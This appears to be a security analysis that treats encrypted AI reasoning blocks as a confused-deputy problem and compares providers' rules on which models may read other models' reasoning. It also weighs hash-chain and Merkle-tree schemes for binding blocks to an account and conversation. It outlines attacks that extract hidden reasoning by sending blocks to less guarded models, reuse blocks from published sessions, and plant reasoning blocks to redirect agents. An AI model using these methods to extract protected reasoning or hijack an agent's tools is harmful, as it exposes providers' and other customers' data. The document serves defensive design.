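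Frantz (2015), replying in a mailing-list thread about *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering each objection with an extension of the capability model. The complaint seems too harsh about forwarders, which Redell had already described in 1974, but Leichter has a point about definitions. Miller and colleagues concede that both objections are correct for one common picture, in which capabilities resemble keys that anyone can copy and hand out. They reject that picture because most real capability systems don't work that way.

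Any program that can copy text can copy an encrypted reasoning block, and the provider's servers don't control the channels through which it might travel, such as email or a public code repository. The best answers to the two objections therefore don't apply to these blocks, whatever their merits for operating systems.

### Attacks that capabilities do not prevent

Even a capability system with controlled channels leaves some deputies open to confusion. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove this for a small programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). Their proof requires a precise definition of a program that is free from confused deputy attacks.

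They model the program as a sequence of commands with a gap where an adversary can insert code. The adversary runs with low permissions, and the deputy's commands run with higher ones. Some memory locations are targets that the adversary would like to change. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for whatever code c the adversary inserts and for every target location r, at least one of these conditions holds at the end:

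- *No adversary control.* Any other code c′ in the gap would have left the same value in r.
- *Direct adversary write.* Some code c″, running alone with only the adversary's permissions, could have put that value in r.

A confused deputy attack requires that the adversary can affect the value but could not have written it without the deputy's help.

The definition is a little too strict for Hardy's compiler, because even honest users affect the billing file, which they can't write to. A longer program, for example, costs more to compile. Rajani and colleagues therefore let programmers mark some commands as *endorsed*, meaning that the deputy is supposed to act on the adversary's input there. Their revised definition applies the two conditions only to stretches of the program without endorsed commands. This is sensible, but it relies on the programmer's judgment, and a mistaken endorsement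 would hide a real attack.

The paper then compares two sets of rules for running programs. Under access control, the system checks permissions when a command writes to a location. Under the paper's capability rules, which are strictly tighter, the system checks earlier and stops any command that would obtain a reference it isn't entitled to write through. Access control allows the attack on the compiler, but the capability rules prevent it because the adversary can never obtain a reference to the billing file to pass along.

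In the compiler attack, the adversary tells the deputy which object to write to. Rajani and colleagues call this *explicit designation*. Their counterexamples use *implicit designation*, where the deputy already legitimately holds the capability and the adversary influences how the deputy uses it. In one, the deputy copies a value from a location the adversary controls into a protected one. They compare this to SQL injection, in which a website visitor types text that makes the site's server alter its database. In another, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value the adversary sets. The capability rules don't block either attack, because the adversary never mentions the protected location.

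In this language, capabilities prevent every attack only if neither the deputy's unendorsed commands nor the initial memory contains a reference to any target that the adversary can't already write to. An adversary gains nothing by attacking such a deputy, but Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions make the language useless for nearly all practical purposes.

Their alternative tracks where values come from. The system labels each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it, and refuses to write the value to a location that requires more trust. The complete version also tracks influence through choices, as in the example with 41 and 42. This version prevents every confused deputy attack in the language, but it takes more work at run time and blocks some harmless programs. Some recent AI systems similarly attach permissions to data.

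Rajani and colleagues present their result as a clarification of a paper by Miller and colleagues, in which one diagram seems to imply that joining names to permissions rules out every confused deputy. In the text around the diagram, Miller and colleagues promise only that a malicious party can't designate a resource it has no right to use, and they warn that no security model stops people from writing bad programs. On that reading, the two papers agree about the compiler, and Rajani and colleagues show how much the earlier guarantee leaves out.

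The formal results cover only writing, and this gap matters a great deal for hidden reasoning. In this language, any command may read through any read reference it has, so disclosing a secret would not count as an attack under the definition.

### The reasoning-block failure in Hardy's terms

Panfilov and colleagues call the less guarded model in their extraction method an unwitting "decryption oracle", meaning a service that decrypts things for people who don't have the key. The table below compares their findings and Green's with the compiler. This comparison is an interpretation of the evidence, not one of their results.

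| Case | Requester | Deputy | Protected object | Authority used | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | A user of the compiler | The compiler | The billing file | The compiler's license to write in its home directory | Whether the user could write to that file |
| Reasoning moved to a less guarded model | The customer who received the block | The service running the less guarded model | The stronger model's hidden reasoning | The provider's decryption key | Whether this model may read that model's reasoning |
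| Block found in a published session | A stranger with an account of their own | The same service | Private information in another customer's reasoning | The provider's decryption key | Whether the provider issued the block to this account |
| Planted reasoning | The victim, who continues a session that an outsider has prepared | The victim's AI agent | Whatever the agent's tools can change | The victim's own permissions | Whether the block belongs to this conversation |

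*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes *authentication*, which establishes who is making a request, from *authorization*, which determines whether they may have what they ask for. In all three cases from 2026, the services correctly authenticated the account by its login and the block by its tag. As with the compiler's license, these checks had little bearing on what the requester was trying to do.

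The published-session case fits the four conditions best. The stranger has no right to read another customer's data, the service can decrypt it, the stranger sends a request, and the service makes the contents accessible to the stranger.

Moving reasoning between models needs a more precise description, because the customer is entitled to part of what the service does. The block exists so that the service can decrypt it and continue the conversation, but the provider forbids the customer to read the reasoning inside. The service should therefore have considered whether the receiving model was likely to disclose that reasoning. Some of the information it needed may already have been in the block. According to Panfilov and colleagues, a block's header can specify the model that wrote it, though this varies by provider. Anthropic's service evidently applied a check of this kind only to Fable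 5.

Planted reasoning fits the conditions least well. The victim, rather than the outsider who prepares the block, sends the request, and the agent then uses permissions that the victim really has. This is closer to the implicit designation that Rajani and colleagues describe, since the outsider supplies a value and the agent acts on tools it already controls. A perfect capability system for the tools would therefore not have prevented it. Prompt injection is the more general practice of hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. Surapani and colleagues describe it as a kind of confused deputy in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority.

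### Ambient authority or a bearer capability

The table treats the provider's decryption key as the counterpart of the compiler's license. On this reading, the fault was ambient authority. The service could decrypt a block because it was the provider's service, regardless of which account made the request. The single global key that the researchers inferred would have covered everyone's reasoning, much as one license covered every file in SYSX. The remedy would be to make decryption depend on who requests it.

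A second reading is that the fault lay in the block. Hardy's user supplied a file name, which anyone might learn or guess and which Tymshare never meant as proof of a right. A reasoning block, by contrast, is a kind of capability, because nobody can forge it, the provider issues it for a client to present later, and it contains the thing it refers to. It also worked for any bearer. On this reading, the service was not confused. It did what the block permitted, and the provider had issued blocks that permitted too much. *Proof-of-Continuity* identifies the same weakness in systems where possession of a token is enough to use it, with no requirement that the use of a right follow from the request that gave rise to it.

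The bearer reading makes better sense of the published sessions. Developers who put session records on GitHub were unknowingly publishing working keys, which give access in a way that file names shouldn't. This reading also connects the failure to an older observation about certificates. In 2003, Miller and colleagues discussed SPKI, an obscure standard in which signed certificates carry permissions and holders can copy them freely. They concluded that programs can use such certificates without becoming confused deputies, provided that each certificate arrives as part of an intact request. SPKI had no specific means of tying a certificate securely to the message it came with, and reasoning blocks had much the same gap in 2026.

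The two readings assign responsibility differently. If blocks are bearer capabilities, customers should presumably guard them like passwords. Anthropic's initial reply to Green leaned toward this view, since the change it considered was a documentation warning. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green accepted most of that reply but not the reliance on application developers. Customers can hardly judge how carefully to guard a string whose contents they aren't allowed to see. On the ambient reading, responsibility lies entirely with the provider, the only party that can add a check.

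The bearer reading is incomplete for moving reasoning between models, though, because it assumes that whoever holds a capability also uses the object. A customer who holds a reasoning block can't read it and instead passes it to a model that can. Limiting the block to its rightful account and conversation would stop strangers from using it, but the rightful customer could still choose which model received it unless the service also had a rule about that.

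Such a rule may have to change after the provider issues the block, for instance when the provider introduces a model with fewer safeguards. The service therefore has to compare the block's origin with a current list of permitted readers, which is effectively an access-control list. A sound design would probably combine both approaches, with the block carrying a narrow scope and the service looking up the rest.

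Hardy might have disliked this, since he wrote that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than of the advantages. But he was writing about whole operating systems, where any program might use either mechanism for any object, and the problem is much smaller for a provider that decrypts reasoning in one place.

### Where the comparison is weak

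When a customer extracts reasoning from their own conversation, the injured party is the provider, just as it was in Hardy's story, where Tymshare ran the service. The cases differ in the requester's claim to the object. Hardy's user had no claim to the billing file, whereas the customer prompted the reasoning, paid for it, and may have supplied the private information in it.

The first of the four conditions, that the user lacks the right, holds here because the provider has decided that customers may not read the reasoning. Someone who thinks customers should be able to read it would regard what the provider calls an attack as a broken commercial rule. Panfilov and colleagues have some sympathy with that view, at least if they set commercial interests aside. The view does not justify a stranger using a block from somebody else's session, and it only partly justifies reading reasoning that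 contains information that could harm people outside the conversation.

Identifying the requester is also harder than it was at Tymshare, where each user had an account. Many companies build applications on a provider's models and send all their users' requests through one account. Green warned that a malicious user might be able to insert a foreign reasoning block into the conversation if the application doesn't filter what users send. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the human user from the operator who runs the application, and both from the agents and tools further down the chain. Checking the account identifies only the operator, so a block that moved between two users of the same application would pass. Tymshare's operating system was in roughly the same position, because it could identify the program making a request but not whom the program was acting for.

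The most serious problem with the comparison is that the deputy is a language model. An operating system's *kernel*, the part that enforces permissions, applies the same rule every time, but a language model has no such rule inside it. Once the service has decrypted a block, the model processes the reasoning as text, together with the customer's instructions. Training can make the model much less likely to reveal the reasoning, but that is weaker protection than a permission check. Even the 0.2% success rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-6.2 Astra means about one success in 500 attempts. A person with an API account can make 500 attempts, but could not guess a valid tag that way.

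Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, proposes treating the model as an untrusted parser, a component that turns text into proposed actions but does not decide whether they are allowed. (The "capability gates" of the title are controls on which tools an agent can see, not capabilities in Hardy's sense.) Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools to expose, but by default none checked each call's values, such as the account a payment would go to, against a policy before executing the call.

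The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is an ordinary program that sits between the model and its tools and checks each call against rules the operator wrote in advance. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain's default code changed the payout account to one an attacker had chosen. ScopeGate refused the identical call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. It also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. An earlier prototype had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that a simple comparison failed to catch. Programs of this kind can have flaws, but a programmer can find such a flaw and fix it permanently. ScopeGate's developer ran these tests, which cover a limited set of attacks.

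Such a gate would help against planted reasoning, which causes harm through tools, but it would not have kept the hidden reasoning secret. Mellafe Zuvic notes that ScopeGate does not restrict the text a model returns to a user, and the extraction required only text. A firm permission check has to come earlier, when the service decides whether to decrypt the block for that model.

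## Rules for which model may read another model's reasoning

A service deciding whether to decrypt a reasoning block for a model needs a rule that considers both the model that wrote the block and the model that would read it. (A model *reads* a block when the service decrypts it and adds the contents to that model's input.) Passing reasoning between models creates two risks. A less safeguarded model may disclose what a stronger model worked out, as happened at all three providers in July 2026. A stronger model may also rely on a weaker model's reasoning when that reasoning is wrong or an outsider planted it. These are failures of confidentiality and integrity, respectively, and computer scientists have had different rules for the two since the 1970s.

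### Confidentiality rules and integrity rules

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) models a military computer shared by people with different clearances. Programs are *subjects*, and the files and other data they use are *objects*. Each has a classification, such as secret or top secret, and a set of need-to-know categories, such as the projects it concerns. A compromise occurs when a program gets information without the right clearance or without a need to know it. Bell and LaPadula wanted to rule this out with certainty.

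The rules now known by their names compare levels, and a level combines a classification with a set of categories. If L(s) is the level of a subject and L(o) the level of an object, then:

- *Reading:* s may read o only if L(o) ≤ L(s).
- *Writing:* s may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

The reading rule stops programs with a low clearance from reading secrets. The writing rule stops a program with a high clearance from copying secrets into a file that low-clearance programs can read. Together they prevent information from moving to a lower clearance level, even if some of the programs are malicious.

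One level is at or below another only if its classification is no higher and the other level includes all of its categories. Some pairs of levels are therefore incomparable, and models at incomparable levels may not read each other's data. For example, a single ranking of safeguard tiers can't order Anthropic's programs for cyber defenders and biologists. If each lifted safeguard counts as a category, neither program is above the other, so models in the two programs may not read each other's reasoning.

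Ken Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, restated these rules and then asked how a computer could keep data correct as well as secret. One of Biba's examples is a database of interstate transportation routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but a malicious change could disrupt military logistics in an emergency. No single security level suits a database that everyone may read and almost nobody may change. Biba therefore gave subjects and objects another label, an integrity level I. For an object, it reflects the damage that tampering could do. For a subject, it reflects how far the system can trust the program and its user not to tamper. The rules are:

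- *Reading:* s may read o only if I(s) ≤ I(o).
- *Writing:* s may write to o only if I(o) ≤ I(s).

These are the confidentiality rules with the inequalities reversed, and they prevent bad data from moving upward. Suppose information passes from object o₁ to o₂ through a subject s. The subject read o₁, so I(s) ≤ I(o₁), and it wrote to o₂, so I(o₂) ≤ I(s). Therefore I(o₂) ≤ I(o₁), and the same holds for a chain of any length.

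Biba called this policy *strict integrity* and also described looser ones. Young observes in a university lecture, *Modeling Integrity*, that only the strict version had much lasting influence and that "the Biba model" usually refers to it. The looser versions are quite relevant to AI services.

### Two models and a one-way rule

Suppose a provider runs a strong model S with strict safeguards and a weaker model W with lighter ones. It gives S and the reasoning S writes a high level on both scales, and gives W and its reasoning a low level on both. The two reading rules then give opposite answers:

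| Transfer | Confidentiality rule | Integrity rule |
|---|---|---|
| W reads reasoning from S | Forbidden | Allowed |
| S reads reasoning from W | Allowed | Forbidden |

If the provider adopts only the confidentiality rule for reading, access is one-way. S can continue a conversation that W began, but W can't read S's reasoning. Because that reasoning never enters W's input, W can't disclose it, however a customer phrases a request and however badly W's training has gone.

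The one-way rule doesn't prevent misplaced trust, because it lets S read W's reasoning, which the integrity rule forbids. If W made a mistake in its reasoning, or an outsider planted something in one of W's blocks, S will read it. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, explains why leaks and bad data need different treatment. A program can't leak a secret it hasn't read, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. Limiting what W reads therefore doesn't stop W from writing bad data.

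Applying both rules with the same levels would stop all reading between the two models. In course notes, Ray (2018) makes this point about any system that uses one label for both purposes, and recommends independent labels. A provider that trusts W's work could give W's reasoning a high integrity level and leave its confidentiality level low, so that S could read it. The integrity label would only record the provider's judgment that W is reliable, which could be wrong.

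Biba's looser policies allow the reading. Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to that data's level and can no longer modify anything above that level. Biba found this awkward because a program could lock itself out of files it needed and could recover only by starting again. Under the *ring* policy, a program may read anything and keeps its own level, but it has to check what it reads. Biba acknowledged that this gives weaker assurance, particularly against indirect harm. A provider with a one-way reading rule has in effect chosen the ring policy for its strongest model, unless it adds some other check.

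The Bell–LaPadula writing rule is harder to apply. Because S works with its own hidden reasoning, the rule would forbid it to write anything W can read, including its answers to customers. A company that sells those answers must therefore exempt them from the rule, and confidentiality still depends on S not repeating its reasoning in them.

### Anthropic's reading rules

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, every reasoning block from a Claude model records which model produced it. When a request includes a block that the requested model isn't permitted to read, the service removes it before the model receives the input. Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Mythos 5.1, Opus 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and earlier Claude models. Of these models, only Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's reasoning, and Opus 5.5 can't read it either.

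Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes the same pattern for two newer models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's reasoning and that of other models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but no other model can read theirs. The table combines these rules with those Anthropic lists for earlier models. It applies to Anthropic's own API and omits some pairs of models.

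| Reasoning written by | Models that can read it include | Models that cannot read it include |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those lines | Every Claude model | None |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5, and the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Both of these, and their 5.1 and 5.2 successors | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 |
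| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos | Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 | Both of these, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Both of these | Every other Claude model |

In the guide to Fable 5.1, Anthropic summarizes the rule as preserving reasoning for the model that produced it or a newer one. Age doesn't explain every entry in the table. Fable 5 can read the reasoning of Opus 5, a newer model, but Opus 5 can't read Fable 5's, so access between those two follows capability. In other cases age and capability give the same order, as when Fable 5.1 reads Fable 5's reasoning.

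Models with different safeguards can sometimes read each other's reasoning. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can read each other's reasoning blocks, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The restrictions that Anthropic describes apply to moves toward less capable models, and these two are equally capable. A rule based only on safeguards would prevent Mythos 5 from reading Fable 5's reasoning. Anthropic limits access to Mythos 5 to approved customers, and the reading rule adds no further restriction between the two models.

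These rules don't limit what the strongest models read. Every Claude model accepts reasoning from Opus 4.8 and older models, so the integrity risk remains whenever a model trusts the reasoning it reads. Anthropic's separate checks on the account and the conversation make it harder for an outsider to plant a reasoning block, but they can't catch a mistake that a weaker model made earlier in the same conversation.

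There are reasonable grounds for accepting this. The stronger model's input already includes the weaker model's visible answers, along with web pages and customers' files of uncertain quality, so blocking only the reasoning would remove one source of error among many. However, users can check a visible answer, while nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the reasoning in an encrypted block. A model may also give more weight to text that looks like its own earlier thinking, which would make errors there more harmful.

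Anthropic's advisor tool has a rule that looks much more like Biba's. An executor model does the work and consults an advisor model, which must be at least as capable as the executor. Fable 5.2 can therefore use only Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 as its advisor, while every executor model can use Fable 5.2. Anthropic presents this as a compatibility requirement, so it probably isn't meant to protect integrity, but it does keep a strong model from taking advice from a weaker one.

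### Dropped blocks and the return to the first model

Anthropic tells developers to keep sending the whole conversation when they change models. If the new model can't read a reasoning block, the service leaves it out of that request, doesn't charge for it and returns no error. The model answers from the rest of the conversation, including the visible messages, tool calls and tool results.

When a conversation starts on Fable 5.1 and moves to Opus 5.5, the service drops Fable 5.1's reasoning from each request that Opus 5.5 answers. The service never edits the customer's copy, so if the conversation returns to Fable 5.1, the same reasoning blocks arrive again and Fable 5.1 can read them. It can also read the reasoning that Opus 5.5 wrote in the meantime. Dropping a block doesn't count as a change to the conversation, so both models' blocks remain valid.

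In an ordinary switch, reasoning disappears permanently only if the developer's own software deletes it. A developer who tidies the history on every switch, or keeps a separate history for each model, loses this benefit. Developers can turn on a report that lists each dropped block and the reason. Without it, they might notice only that the next answer took longer.

Fallback after a refusal mostly works in the same way. Under Anthropic's lists of permitted targets, for example, Fable 5.2 may fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5; Opus 5 may fall back to Opus 4.8; and Sonnet 5.5 may fall back to Sonnet 5. The table, or the list behind it, excludes every permitted fallback model from reading the refusing model's reasoning blocks.

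Anthropic's servers don't perform fallback for Haiku 5.5, so the developer has to retry a declined request. If the developer retries with Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic lets that model read Haiku 5.5's earlier reasoning. This is an exception of sorts, but it fits the one-way rule because the reasoning moves to a more capable model.

A classifier can also interrupt a model partway through an answer. If the service wasn't streaming the answer (sending it piece by piece as the model wrote it), it discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts again. If it was streaming, the fallback model continues from the partial text and receives nothing else from the interrupted output. Anthropic instructs developers to delete the reasoning that precedes this handoff before they send the turn back. Reasoning from before an interruption therefore isn't kept, unlike reasoning from earlier turns.

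When a classifier declines a request because it asks the model to reproduce its hidden reasoning in its answer, the service does not attempt a fallback. Anthropic's refusal here addresses the visible answer, which a rule about who may read the reasoning does not cover.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's documented rule lets models read each other's reasoning only within the same model family, which is a single level in Bell and LaPadula's terms. Reasoning shared within a family is therefore only as safe from disclosure as the family's least protected model. Anthropic's one-way rule, by contrast, can separate a strong model from a weaker one released alongside it.

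The documented boundary is stricter than the behavior researchers saw in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 models could also use reasoning from older models. OpenAI may have tightened the rule afterward. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* treats GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as one family and lists persisted reasoning among the features GPT-6 supports.

According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, developers using GPT-5.6 or a newer OpenAI model can choose whether the model receives reasoning from all earlier turns or only from the current one. The setting has no option to select reasoning by the model that wrote it, so OpenAI still makes that decision.

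Older discussions on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that the company once had a narrower rule. In *Using previous_response_id fails when swapping from reasoning -> non-reasoning models*, a user reports an error stating that only the model that generated a piece of reasoning could receive it. Applying the confidentiality and integrity rules together, with the same levels, produces this same-model rule. It prevents both kinds of transfer, but every change of model loses the earlier reasoning.

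In another thread, *Switching model with Responses API breaks multi-shot context*, a user quotes an error from sending reasoning to a model that doesn't reason before it answers. The error message included an instruction to remove the reasoning and try again. A participant also complained that OpenAI hadn't documented why such a conversation couldn't continue on the new model. These are users' reports, and they probably predate the family rule.

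The July tests found no limits on reusing reasoning between Google's Gemini models, and the researchers described the providers' later fixes without separating them by provider. The test results don't show whether Gemini models can still read one another's reasoning under stricter conditions or whether Google has added a rule about which models may read it.

### What the rules cost

Under a one-way rule, a customer who moves a conversation from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 keeps all the earlier reasoning. A customer who moves to a cheaper or older model loses it. Anthropic warns that the new model then has to plan again, which can make the first turn after the switch slower and more expensive, but doesn't say how large the increase is.

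At list prices, Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A router, a program that chooses a model for each request, might move a conversation containing 10,000 tokens of Fable 5.2's reasoning to Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 could read that reasoning, the customer would pay 4 cents for it as new input. If Opus 5.5 has to redo the work in 10,000 tokens of its own, the customer pays 20 cents and waits for them to be generated. The actual loss will often be smaller, because the visible answers and tool results preserve much of what the first model worked out.

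Such a switch can still save money. Fable 5.2's output costs $40 per million tokens, twice as much as Opus 5.5's, so the router recovers the extra 16 cents after about 8,000 more output tokens. This ignores the cost of building a new cache, which any change of model involves. A long task handed over once can easily make up the loss. A router that alternates between the models does worse, because Opus 5.5 lacks Fable 5.2's latest reasoning each time it takes over, although Fable 5.2 can read everything when the task returns to it.

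Fallback should matter less to total cost if it remains as rare as Anthropic reported when it launched Fable 5. But for the customers it affects, the loss comes at an inconvenient time, since they didn't choose to switch. Anthropic advises developers who write their own retries to stay on the fallback model afterward, which avoids repeated refusals but leaves the original model's reasoning unused for longer.

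How much a rule disrupts developers also depends on how the service handles an unreadable block. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a failure in February 2026, when the makers of LiteLLM, a tool that distributes requests, spread OpenAI traffic across several accounts. Follow-up requests returned an error because the encrypted reasoning came from a different account. A model rule that returned errors would disrupt a router in much the same way as this account check. It would also encourage developers to delete reasoning so that their requests go through, as OpenAI's older message told them to do, and the first model then couldn't use that reasoning when the conversation returned to it. Dropping the block for one request avoids both problems, but a developer who hasn't turned on the report may not realize that the model is working without part of the conversation.

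## Binding a reasoning block to its account and conversation

Context binding makes a reasoning block valid only for its own account and only after the messages that originally preceded it. If the only rule were about which models may read a block, a stranger could copy a Fable 5.2 block out of a published session and send it to Fable 5.2, which may read its own reasoning. The account is fairly easy to check, but the conversation is much harder because developers often have good reasons to change it partway through.

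### Checking the account

A stateless service keeps no list of the blocks it has issued, so each block has to carry evidence of where it came from. Panfilov and colleagues propose putting the user's identifier in the block's associated data and checking it against the logged-in account.

A service can compare the account that received the block (*a*) with the account that now sends it (*c*) in two ways.

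- *Matching by decryption:* the service uses *c* as the associated data and tries to decrypt the block. If *c* isn't *a*, the tag doesn't match and decryption fails.
- *Matching by lookup:* the block carries *a* in a readable header that the tag protects. The service verifies the tag, reads *a*, and looks up whether *c* may use *a*'s blocks.

Matching by decryption is simpler, but it fails the same way whether a block is damaged or comes from the wrong account, and it accepts only an exact match. A company might want its testing and production accounts to continue the same conversation. To allow this, the service needs *a* so that it can look up whether the two accounts belong together. Putting *a* in the block is safe because *c* still comes from the login.

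According to Panfilov and colleagues, the account check completely prevents one customer from using another's reasoning. It does not separate users of one application who share an account. A stricter design in *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) requires every piece of stored context to have an authenticated owner, either a user or an agent. Since October 20, a company can tell Anthropic which of its end customers each request is for, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. A finer check would need this information, but the stated purpose is to let Anthropic restrict one end customer without restricting the whole company, and Anthropic still ties reasoning blocks to the company's account.

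### Chaining each block to the one before it

A conversation has no login, and a stateless service has no independent record of which conversation a request belongs to. An appendix by Panfilov and colleagues proposes to solve this with a *hash chain*, in which each block includes a fingerprint of the block before it. A hash function H computes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same one. The proposed formula is:

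τₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ H(τₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

Here n is a block's position in the session, τₙ is the reasoning in block n, user_id and session_id identify the account and conversation, and ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end. Salts, which are extra values mixed into the input, usually stop people from guessing a short text by hashing likely candidates, but the proposal doesn't specify how the service would choose or store them. The service places the result in the associated data of block n + 1.

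In a session with three blocks, the third would therefore depend on the second. If someone replaced the second block or moved the third into another session, the service would compute a different fingerprint and the third block's tag would no longer match.

The notation has a flaw that an engineer would need to resolve before building this. The appendix defines τₙ as reasoning, but the formula makes τₙ₊₁ a hash. If τ stands for a hash throughout, each link depends on the previous link and no reasoning ever enters the chain, so swapping one piece of reasoning for another would go unnoticed. Writing rₙ for the reasoning and tₙ for the hash gives a version that works:

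tₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ H(rₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

This fits the accompanying description, which binds each block to its session and its immediate predecessor. The description mentions user turns, but the formula covers only reasoning, so the developer's instructions, the tools and the user's messages could change without affecting any link. The paper's main text suggests a better design, in which the tag also protects the exact prompt and the preceding conversation. That matters because, according to Anthropic, users could access Claude's reasoning by editing the conversation before a block.

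The session identifier is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if the client sends it, a person who copies a whole session can copy the identifier too. It is independent evidence only if the service keeps its own record of sessions.

Panfilov and colleagues concede that chaining alone wouldn't stop someone from replaying a complete conversation, in order, to a model that will transcribe it. They argue that it would still make extraction much harder, because the attacker would need the full session instead of a single block. This is a real obstacle for someone who has found a stray block, but a weaker one for customers extracting reasoning from their own conversations, because they already have the whole session. Many of the agent records that people publish are also complete. The account check addresses published records, but only a rule about models addresses customers' own conversations.

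The appendix does not include the model in the binding, but the main text recommends that the provider reject any block written by a different model version from the one now answering. These positions are hard to reconcile because the appendix also supports letting customers move a conversation to a cheaper model, which is the same move the extraction method relied on. A one-way rule like Anthropic's would resolve the conflict by dropping the stronger model's reasoning when a conversation moves to a weaker model.

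*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system that lets customers verify how a provider ran a model, includes the model's identifier in a chain of values linking the turns of a session. It computes each turn's value from that identifier, the session, the turn number, the previous turn's value, hashes of the input, output and history, and a random number that hides the contents. At the next turn, it checks the session, the turn number, the history and the exact form of any hidden reasoning that is sent back. The system is meant to protect customers from the provider, but a provider protecting its own reasoning would need most of the same inputs. The chain alone can't reveal a return to an earlier turn or a second branch, so the client has to keep the latest value it verified to detect either.

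### Shortening a chained conversation

Compaction breaks a simple chain. If the second of three blocks disappears, the service can no longer compute the fingerprint that the third block needs. Panfilov and colleagues list four properties that a practical scheme could have, and the first two differ in how much shortening they allow:

- *P1, ordering:* if block Y depends on block X, the service can verify that X came first.
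- *P2, full integrity:* every block directly follows its original predecessor, with nothing removed in between.
- *P3, leak monitoring:* the provider continually compares published text with reasoning that comes to light through support requests or abuse reports, and flags the accounts involved.
- *P4, no replay:* the service never accepts the same block twice, in the same session or any other.

P1 still holds after compaction because the remaining blocks keep their order, but P2 holds only if the service recalculates every later link. The appendix therefore requires P1 everywhere and P2 only within stretches that compaction has left intact. It uses a Merkle tree to provide both.

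A Merkle tree summarizes many items in a single fingerprint. For a session with four blocks, the service hashes each block to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then combines them in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∥ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∥ h₄)

R = H(h₁₂ ∥ h₃₄)

R is the root of the tree. Suppose compaction removes blocks 1 and 2, and the provider keeps h₁₂ and R. When the client sends blocks 3 and 4, the service computes h₃₄ from them, combines it with h₁₂ and compares the result with R. A match shows that both blocks belong to this session, in this order, with nothing missing between them. Even in a session of 1,024 blocks, checking one block takes only ten other fingerprints, or 320 bytes with a 256-bit hash.

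But the proposal requires the provider to keep the roots, so a service that adopted it would no longer be stateless. Roots take little storage, but whichever server receives the next request needs the current one, and the provider has to decide how long to keep roots for customers to whom it has promised to retain nothing.

*VCT* (2026), a system for keeping verifiable records of conversations, openly accepts that drawback. It gives each branch of a conversation its own hash chain, computes a root for the conversation from the ends of those chains, and computes a root for the account from the roots of its conversations. When a customer deletes a conversation, the system replaces its root with a hash of a deletion marker, the old root and the time. *VCT* handles branches and deletions in more detail than the appendix does, but it is designed to let outsiders check a record's integrity. A provider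 would need additional rules to decide which account or model may use the reasoning in that record.

P4 is the weakest part of the proposal, because clients of a stateless service have to resend the same blocks at every turn. It also conflicts with the appendix's support for branching, since both branches need the blocks from before the split. The system in *Protecting Context and Prompts* prevents replay by numbering requests instead of blocks. It refuses a signed request with an out-of-date number, but a new request can include the old history. The service still has to remember the latest number, but the scheme would work with an ordinary client.

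Panfilov and colleagues also suggest watching for accounts that rapidly send the same block in many sessions or cause unusually many decryption errors. This monitoring would probably be more useful than P4 because it looks for abuse without forbidding the normal way of continuing a conversation.

The paper reports no experiment on any of these defenses. The providers had already changed their services before it appeared, so the failure of the original extraction method is evidence about those changes, not this design.

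### Blocks that are already public

These checks don't protect blocks that providers issued before adding them, because the old blocks contain no account or session for a service to compare. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the only remedy is for the provider to retire the old keys and refuse to decrypt anything made with them. Every copy of an old block would then become useless at once, including copies nobody knows about. Customers would also lose the use of blocks in their own archives, and an agent paused halfway through a long task would have to resume without its earlier reasoning.

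To soften this, the appendix proposes a limited period during which the service accepts both old and new blocks. Customers could then submit old transcripts and receive new blocks bound to their account, once the provider had confirmed that they owned the original session. But published blocks stay readable until the period ends, so a longer period also gives anyone collecting other people's logs more time to read the blocks in them. The provider also can't confirm ownership from an old block, because old blocks don't record an owner. It would need old request logs or some other record, which may not exist for customers with zero data retention.

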